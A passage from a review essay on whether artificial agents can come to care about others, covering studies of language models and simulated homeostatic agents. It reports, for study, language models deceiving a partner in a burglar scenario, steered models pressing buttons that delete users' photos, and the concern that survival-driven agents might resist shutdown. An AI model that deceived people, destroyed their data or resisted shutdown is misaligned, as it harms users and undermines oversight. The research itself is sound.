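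Neither essay reports an experiment. Byrnes's argument seems stronger for a system that keeps learning from its own rewards. But the correction he describes requires repeated experience, so spillover could persist in a robot that stops learning once it leaves the factory, or in situations that a robot rarely encounters. Spillover that persists only for these reasons would be too unreliable to depend on in a care home.

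If he is right, the shared-needs argument has a problem even when the robot's needs match the man's. An engineer could give the robot a hunger exactly like the man's, and it would still learn just as quickly that his hunger doesn't hurt it. The robot would need a mechanism that makes his hunger matter to it. That mechanism could work from any accurate estimate of how hungry he is, including one from the kitchen's records.

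### Sutskever on using the same circuit

In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, briefly described the view that Byrnes rejects. He suggested that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He mentioned mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals, and said he thinks such empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", since that is the most efficient way to model them.

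Sutskever relies on likeness in sentience, which is much broader than likeness in needs. But if likeness produces care, a sentient AI should care most about other AIs, which would share its needs as well as its sentience. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, with humans a very small fraction. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

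About ten minutes later, Sutskever said he feels strongly that evolution has "baked in" people's social desires, such as the wish to be in good standing with others, though he finds it mysterious how. This fits Byrnes better. Evolution could connect the sensor for smell to reward, whereas the brain has to work out social standing from many pieces of information. Sutskever considered whether evolution might have marked a fixed location in the brain as the thing to care about, but rejected this because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. His remarks concern social desires in general, not empathy in particular, but care for others poses the same puzzle, and there would be less to explain if care simply emerged from an efficient circuit.

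*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a more specific version of the one-circuit idea, in which our model of other people's emotions is "writing to the same memory address" from which we read our own. Byrnes's question applies here too, since something has to keep the brain from learning to use separate addresses for other people's emotions and our own.

### How language models represent their own trouble and a user's

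Researchers can check whether a language model uses similar internal activity for harm to itself and harm to others. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) did this with 25 open-weight models. It compared each model's activity on sentences about pain, including grief and humiliation, with its activity on sentences about fear, other bad feelings and neutral matters. The difference gave a "pain direction" for each model. The study then measured activity along that direction during 420 short conversations, in standard deviations from the model's average.

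| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User harms or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |

Conversations with users who had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest pain score of all 21 kinds (−1.43), below casual chat. So the models seem to share activity between their own trouble and a user's for badness in general, but not for pain. If that is right, step 3 of Millidge's argument holds for them only at a coarse level.

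One reason for caution is that Tagliabue and colleagues built the pain direction by subtracting what pain has in common with fear and other bad feelings, so they had already removed much of what self and other might share. Another is that they took their readings just before the model replied, so the direction might track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own. That would fit Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that a model represents the current speaker separately from the other party.

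Adding the pain direction to a model's activity didn't make it more considerate. Tagliabue and colleagues gave fine-tuned Qwen models a choice of buttons, some of which would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. With the pain direction added, the models chose harmful buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, even when pressing them gained the models nothing. Without it, they did so in 0% to 5%. This doesn't show that the models felt anything, but it is some reason to doubt that a machine will care more if it can suffer, since people in severe pain aren't always considerate either.

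A model can also represent empathy without being inclined to act on it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that a simple statistical test on the internal activity of three language models detected empathic content almost perfectly. The test scored 0.996 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on a model that had no safety training. A model presumably needs to represent both empathy and cruelty to write kind and cruel characters.

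### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create the overlap deliberately. Their inspiration was research suggesting that neural responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlap more than usual in extreme altruists, and less than usual in people with psychopathic traits. In each pair of training prompts, one gives the model the goal of stealing an object and has it suggest a room to itself, while the other gives Bob that goal and has the model suggest a room to him. Training then reduces the mean squared difference between the model's activity on the two prompts at one chosen layer.

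To test the result, the researchers told the model that it was in a house with a burglar called Bob, and that both of them wanted to steal an expensive object. They also told it which room held that object and which held a cheap one, and that Bob didn't know. Bob then asked where the expensive object was, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the wrong room. The figures after training are averages over five training runs, each tested on 250 examples.

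| Model | Deceptive at first | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports different figures for Mistral, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after. The drop was large in both versions, but the starting rate evidently depends on details of the set-up.

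The effect carried over to some new stories. In a treasure hunt story, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell to 6.6% and 0.5%. The models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own. When they and Bob had seen the same object in different places, two of the three always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95% of the time. Scores on a general test of ability hardly changed for Mistral and fell slightly for the others.

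This is a real change in behaviour, but it need not involve care. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would presumably direct itself to the room that contains it. Training the model to process Bob's case the same way may just teach it to name that room whoever asks. Carauleanu and colleagues measured deception, not concern, and their test can't show whether the model is concerned for Bob's welfare or has only stopped treating him differently from itself.

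They also trained simulated agents, with results that raise a similar doubt. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent didn't know, and tended to follow the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then trained it to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby, and it came to behave much like agents that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent can hardly lure a follower without reacting to its presence, so training the blue agent to react less would reduce the luring even if it didn't care what happened to the red one.

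Overlap training hasn't been tried on unlike needs, since the model and Bob want the same object, and it may not help with them. In the care home, the robot gets its energy from a charging dock and the man gets his from the kitchen. If training made the robot treat "where can he get energy?" exactly like "where can I get energy?", it would send him to the dock. To be useful, the training would have to make the robot treat his running low as just as important as its own, without assuming that the remedy is the same. Carauleanu and colleagues leave overlap between an AI's preferences and a user's to future work, and note that some tasks require keeping self and other distinct.

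### Frog and Toad

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for overlap that arises without direct training. Small neural networks learned to play Frog in a game with a partner, Toad, who has identical abilities. Players lose energy on rough ground and get stuck when they run out. Frog can hop, jump for flies, leap ahead, or help by giving up one unit of energy so that Toad gains two. Neither can get far alone, because the game moves forward only if both do. The networks trained on about six million game states, each labelled with the approximately best action.

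To measure mirroring, Wyrick took each neuron's increase in activity when Frog was in distress and its increase when Toad was, and used the smaller of the two as the neuron's score. In a network he examined closely, one neuron had an average activity of 0.003 when neither player was in distress and 0.039 when Toad was. Its activity rose more when Frog was in distress, so its score was the increase for Toad, about 0.036. The index for the whole network is the average score of all its neurons.

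In this network, the neurons that responded to both players' distress, called mirroring neurons, led mainly to leaping ahead, which gets Frog away from rough ground. Wyrick calls this a self-preservation circuit. Helping came through two other routes. One used only neurons that responded mostly to Toad's distress, and the other combined them with mirroring neurons. Wyrick regards the combined route as a functional counterpart of affective empathy. Both routes required the network to register that Toad was the one in trouble.

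The mirroring index also rose early in training, once a network could play reasonably well, and then declined steadily as its play kept improving. Byrnes would expect something like this, since a network that learns more should get better at distinguishing its own trouble from its partner's. The parallel is only rough, because these networks learned from labelled answers and had no rewards that could spill over.

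The training labels limit what the study can show about care. Frog helps because "help" was labeled the right answer, partly because a stranded Toad holds Frog up. Both players have the same abilities and the same need for energy, so the study can't show what happens when needs differ.

### Using one goal to model another

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, criticize overlap training for relying mainly on intuition and for depending on correctly finding a model's representations of itself and others. Their own method starts from the same idea but comes closer to testing the case where the other wants something different. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started from the food collector's network weights and was penalized for moving far from them. It watched the edge-seeker and a randomly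 moving decoy, and had to infer the edge-seeker's goal.

After 35 rounds, the system imitated the edge-seeker far better than a random walk would and came close to the edge-seeker's own performance. So a system that began with one goal could learn to model an agent with another. Kuhn and colleagues didn't compare it with a system that started from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much the food collector's weights helped. The two agents also had the same design and moves, and the researchers haven't yet tested how performance falls off as observer and target become less alike.

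The system only had to predict. Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine an agent's own policy with the policy it has inferred for the other, using some function *f*:

combined policy = *f*(own policy, other's policy)

They suggest that an agent acting on such a combination would tend to care for others, but that depends on *f*. If the designer chose a weighted average and gave the other's policy a weight of zero, the robot could model the man's hunger perfectly and still leave him without lunch.

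## Experiments with artificial agents that have needs of their own

In the combined policy that Kuhn and colleagues propose, a designer decides how much another agent's goals count. Other researchers hope that a machine with needs of its own would come to care about people without a designer deciding how much they count. They have begun to test parts of this idea in simulated worlds, some simple enough to check by hand.

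### The proposal

People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself, as living things do. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and help regulate behaviour. A machine with a similar process might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which could motivate it and help it evaluate what it does. Man and Damasio also expect such a machine to work better across a range of environments.

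This explains at most why a machine would care what happens to itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues extended the idea to other people in 2023, because they feared that AI without empathy would make harmful and irreversible decisions. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how concern for oneself might grow into concern for others. It starts from an agent that can break down for good and, to avoid this over a long period, should keep as many options open as it can. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so keeping a partner in working order often helps the agent. The agent also has no fixed boundary between itself and the rest of the world, so it may come to treat a reliable partner that works well with it as an extension of itself, and protect the partner's options along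 with its own.

The point about useful partners gives the care-home robot a reason to look after the staff who repair it, but much less reason to look after a confused resident who can do nothing for it. The point about an extended self might supply a better motive, but it also favours reliable partners over a confused resident. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave how agents with different bodily constraints interact to future work.

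### Agents that can share food

Brown capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a minimal version of this situation. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to a partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

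Under the homeostatic rule, the possessor earns reward when its drive falls. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when its energy is low. A possessor that eats at every step never runs low, so its own reward gives it no incentive to pass food. It also loses no reward if the partner starves and the episode ends, because an agent whose drive stays constant earns no further reward.

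Yoshida and Man compared four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor observes the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts as part of the possessor's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive is

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

A one-step calculation shows why this coupling changes the possessor's choice. Suppose its own energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing food lowers the coupled drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. It also leaves the possessor with a 10% chance of running low, which raises the drive by 0.29 on average. Passing therefore lowers the drive overall, and would do so with any weight above 0.1. If both agents are low, the possessor does better to eat first unless the weight is above 1.

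Yoshida and Man trained 20 possessors in each condition. Only those coupled to the partner's energy kept both agents alive for long. Possessors that could observe the partner's energy but weren't coupled to it did no better than those with no access to it. Coupled possessors that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. Coupled possessors that could observe it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

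The results were similar in two larger worlds. In the grid world, the possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the field, both agents move freely and can feed each other.

The agents' bodies are vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's own sense only in the field. In the other worlds, a hungry possessor can act as well as a fed one until the episode ends. In the field, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and an accident can reduce either agent's energy to that level at any time. Each agent therefore has a selfish reason to keep the other alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this kind of mutual dependence to lead to care, but the agents didn't learn to help without coupling.

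It was a hard test for that theory, though, because an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. The agents also discounted the future so steeply that a reward 500 steps away counted less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Agents that looked further ahead might have learned to keep their rescuers alive.

### The same result without learning

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, obtained the same pattern from a much simpler controller, which plans by a fixed formula and does not learn. An agent's distress is how far its energy falls below a set point. The controller multiplies the partner's distress by a coupling weight, adds the result to the agent's own distress, and chooses the action it predicts will leave the agent in the best internal state.

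In the simplest task, the possessor holds the only item of food and has an energy of 0.55, while its partner has 0.20. Without coupling, the possessor eats the food and ends at 0.79, and the partner falls to 0.19. With a coupling weight of 0.95, the possessor passes the food and ends at 0.54, and the partner rises to 0.44. The possessor starts to pass the food at a weight of about 0.91, so the partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as the possessor's own.

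Sanyal measures distress as a plain shortfall, which probably explains why the switch comes only at such a high weight. On that measure, an item of food relieves as much distress in a starving partner as in a mildly hungry possessor. If distress were the square of the shortfall and the set point were, say, 0.8, eating the food would relieve about 0.06 and passing it about 0.24. Passing would then be the better choice at any weight above roughly 0.26. An engineer who wants a robot to put the neediest first could therefore get much of the effect from the shape of the drive function, without making the robot value others almost as much as itself.

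When Sanyal gave the controller a wrong figure for the partner's energy, it stopped helping, just as it did with the coupling switched off. To help, a coupled agent needs roughly accurate information about its partner, as well as enough time and food. In a corridor where the possessor had to fetch food and carry it to the partner, it helped at weights of 0.25 and above as long as living and moving used little energy. When they used more, it did not rescue the partner at any weight up to 1.

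Sanyal doesn't claim to have built an empathic agent, and acknowledges that observation was bound to fail in this controller. When the weight is zero, information about the partner can't affect the score. The experiment therefore can't show that observing another's need would be useless to a more complex agent, which might have some other reason to help.

### Whether the agents' own needs did any work

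The possessors that let their partners starve had the same needs as those that saved them. In these experiments, then, having needs of one's own wasn't enough for helping. It isn't clear that it was necessary either. If we put Yoshida and Man's coupled drive into the homeostatic rule, the reward splits into two parts:

reward = β(fall in own drive) + 0.5β(fall in partner's drive)

The second part is half the reward the partner would get for recovering. A possessor with no needs would lose the first part and keep the second, so it would presumably still feed the partner, perhaps more often. Yoshida and Man didn't include such an agent, so their experiments support the claim that coupling can produce helping, but not the larger claim that a machine must be vulnerable before it can care.

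Sanyal distinguishes coupling from a bonus for the partner's welfare because, with coupling, the partner's distress first changes the agent's own internal state. This is a real difference in how the controller works, but the controller's score includes the coupled distress, so the partner's hunger lowers the score much as it would with a welfare term.

It is also unclear whether coupling produces something like concern or something like personal distress, since either would fit the fall in the agent's drive when its partner recovers. Unlike Batson's participants, the simulated possessors have no easy way to leave. If they could look away without penalty, and their drive depended on what they saw, the reward rule would favour looking away. An engineer could prevent this by having the robot keep estimating a resident's hunger even when it can't see them.

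Whether empathy requires vulnerability matters because vulnerable agents could be dangerous. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot able to feel pain might try to eliminate its sources, possibly including people. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but they argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. If coupling works in machines without a drive to survive, designers may not have to choose between these risks.

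### Reading a partner from one's own expressions

In the experiments described so far, the possessor received the partner's energy or drive directly from the simulation. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, suggested that agents might instead infer it from visible behaviour. They tried this in the 2025 paper, in the experiment that comes closest to self-simulation.

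Both agents have the same *encoder*, a small network with fixed random weights that turns an agent's internal state into an outward expression of five numbers. The possessor knows its own states and observes its own expressions, so it can train a *decoder* to work out the state from the expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression. If the decoded state is *s*, it takes the partner's drive to be *s*², the formula for its own drive.

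The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average in the grid world. Where there are two figures, the first is for a possessor that observed the partner's raw expression, and the second is for one that observed the decoded state.

| Decoder | Observing only | Coupled only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the possessor's own expressions | 356 / 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 / 2,812 |
| Untrained | 368 / 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

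An agent in this world loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1. A partner that started at its set point of 0 and never ate would last 333 steps, so possessors that only observed the partner hardly helped it. Coupled possessors with trained decoders kept it alive at least six times as long. The benefit of adding observation to coupling is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for survival with and without observation (2,812 and 2,147 steps) overlap.

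The experiment shows that an agent can learn from its own case to interpret another's expressions and use the result to help. But two features of the design limit what we can conclude from it about robots and people. First, the agents had identical encoders, so a decoder that worked for the possessor was certain to work for the partner. Yoshida and Man compare this to animals of one species, which express emotions through similar mechanisms. Second, Yoshida and Man set the coupling weight of 0.5 themselves, so the possessor learned what its partner's expressions meant but didn't learn to give them any importance. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes over whether care can arise from learning alone.

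### When the partner is built differently

Yoshida and Man didn't test agents that differ, but we can use their formulas to calculate roughly what would happen. The three cases below are invented illustrations. In each, the possessor estimates the partner's drive as the square of the state it reads from the partner's display, and giving food or company raises the corresponding state by 0.1.

| How the partner differs | True state, before and after help | True drive | Possessor's estimate of the drive |
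|---|---|---|---|
| Its display is reversed | Energy −0.6 to −0.5 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Its set point is 0.5, not 0 | Energy 0 to 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.01 |
| It also needs company | Company −0.8 to −0.7 | 0.64 to 0.49 | 0 to 0 |

The partner with the reversed display shows 0.6 when its energy is −0.6, so the possessor registers a starving partner as overfed. The possessor still helps, because the drive function squares the deviation, which removes the sign, and feeding the partner therefore earns a reward. If the drive function counted only shortfalls, as it does in Sanyal's controller, the possessor would register no distress and do nothing.

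With the different set point, the possessor reads the partner's energy correctly but still treats it badly. It estimates that a partner at 0 has everything it needs and that feeding it would make things worse. A meal improves this partner's condition whenever its energy is below 0.45, but the possessor predicts an improvement only below −0.05. Between those two values, it withholds food that the partner needs. It would keep the partner alive at around 0, permanently hungry. A care-home robot could make the same mistake with a man who needs extra food after an operation.

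The partner that needs company resembles the widow, although company is only part of what she has lost. The possessor has never needed company, so its decoder doesn't include loneliness in its estimate, and the possessor gains nothing by relieving it. If loneliness also changed the partner's display, the result might be worse, because the decoder can only interpret the change as a change in energy. The possessor might then respond to a lonely partner by repeatedly bringing it food.

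Of these errors, the reversed display needs no remedy as long as the drive is symmetrical. Correcting the set point takes a single number, which the robot could get from a dietitian. For the missing need, an engineer would have to add a term for the partner's loneliness to the robot's drive and give the robot some way to estimate it. The robot wouldn't have to be capable of loneliness itself, because the coupling formula requires only an estimate of how badly off the partner is, which could come from asking her. In this design, likeness matters for reading a partner by one's own expressions but isn't needed for her condition to affect the robot's drive.

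Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled possessors with untrained decoders, whose weights were random, kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps on average. They suggest that this may have something to do with energy being continuous in the grid world, since it didn't happen in the food-sharing world. The reversed display may also help to explain it. In some runs, the square of a random decoder's output might happen to fall when the partner ate, so coupling would reward feeding, as it does with the reversed display. In other runs it might rise, and the partner would starve. The averages for untrained decoders have very wide confidence intervals, about 800 steps either way, as one would expect if success depended partly on luck. But this explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two worlds, and checking it would require looking at the individual runs.

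### Learning what the other wants

A robot could also try to find out how others differ from it. The simulated robot in an early study, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), instead imagined changing places with another agent and judged the result by its own values. The designers chose how much weight this judgment had relative to the robot's own interests. In one world, the robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they took longer to learn to survive, because getting rid of the cat also removed the only danger in the room.

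In the other world, the robot collected batteries that a human could also use. A first battery was worth 1 to either of them, a second 0.9, and so on. The batteries were divided most equally when the robot gave both sides equal weight. But this worked because the designers had made the human value batteries exactly as the robot did. Bussmann and colleagues recognize the problem, and note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not.

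In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) designed a system that can correct some differences of this kind. Suppose the learning agent wants green pellets and sees another agent go left towards a red one. The move makes no sense given the learner's own values. A network therefore changes the scene just enough that the learner would have made the same move. If the network turns the red pellet green, the learner can treat the other agent as valuing red pellets the way it values green ones itself. The researchers compare this to someone who dislikes liquorice but understands another person's pleasure in it by imagining chocolate.

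The system also affected the learner's behavior when the researchers combined the learner's own rewards with those it had inferred for the other agent. In some games, the learner could press a button to open a door that blocked the other agent's way to its pellets. It usually did, even though it lost a point by pressing the button and opening the door didn't help it win. In other games, where it could earn points by harming the other agent, it did so less often than a selfish learner.

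This nearly solves trigger mismatch. A robot that had watched residents at mealtimes might learn to see a lunch tray as a kind of charging dock. But the method needs something in the learner's own world that plays a similar role, and Senadeera and colleagues say it applies only when the two agents are analogous enough. If none of the situations the robot values or avoids resembles losing someone, altering the scene would not help it understand the widow. The two agents must also share the same possible actions, and each new individual requires a new network.

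Kuhn and colleagues allow the learner's values to change, so their food collector's networks could become a model of the edge-seeker. The system estimates how the other agent sees the world, predicts where each possible move would lead, and assigns each outcome a value. It uses these values to predict what will happen next, then adjusts its networks to reduce the error in those predictions.

The system can tell the edge-seeker from the random decoy because a model of purposeful behaviour predicts random movement badly. Kuhn and colleagues think that knowledge of how actions change the world helps the system, while the value it places on different outcomes has to shift. They had no comparison that could confirm this. If they are right, the two agents were usefully similar in what they could do rather than in which outcomes they valued. That would be encouraging for a robot whose needs differ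 from ours, provided it moved and acted somewhat as we do.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they selected a starting agent similar in structure to the target and haven't tested greater differences in design or task. A robot watching a widow decide whether to keep her husband's shoes would have much less in common with her than the starting agent had with its target.
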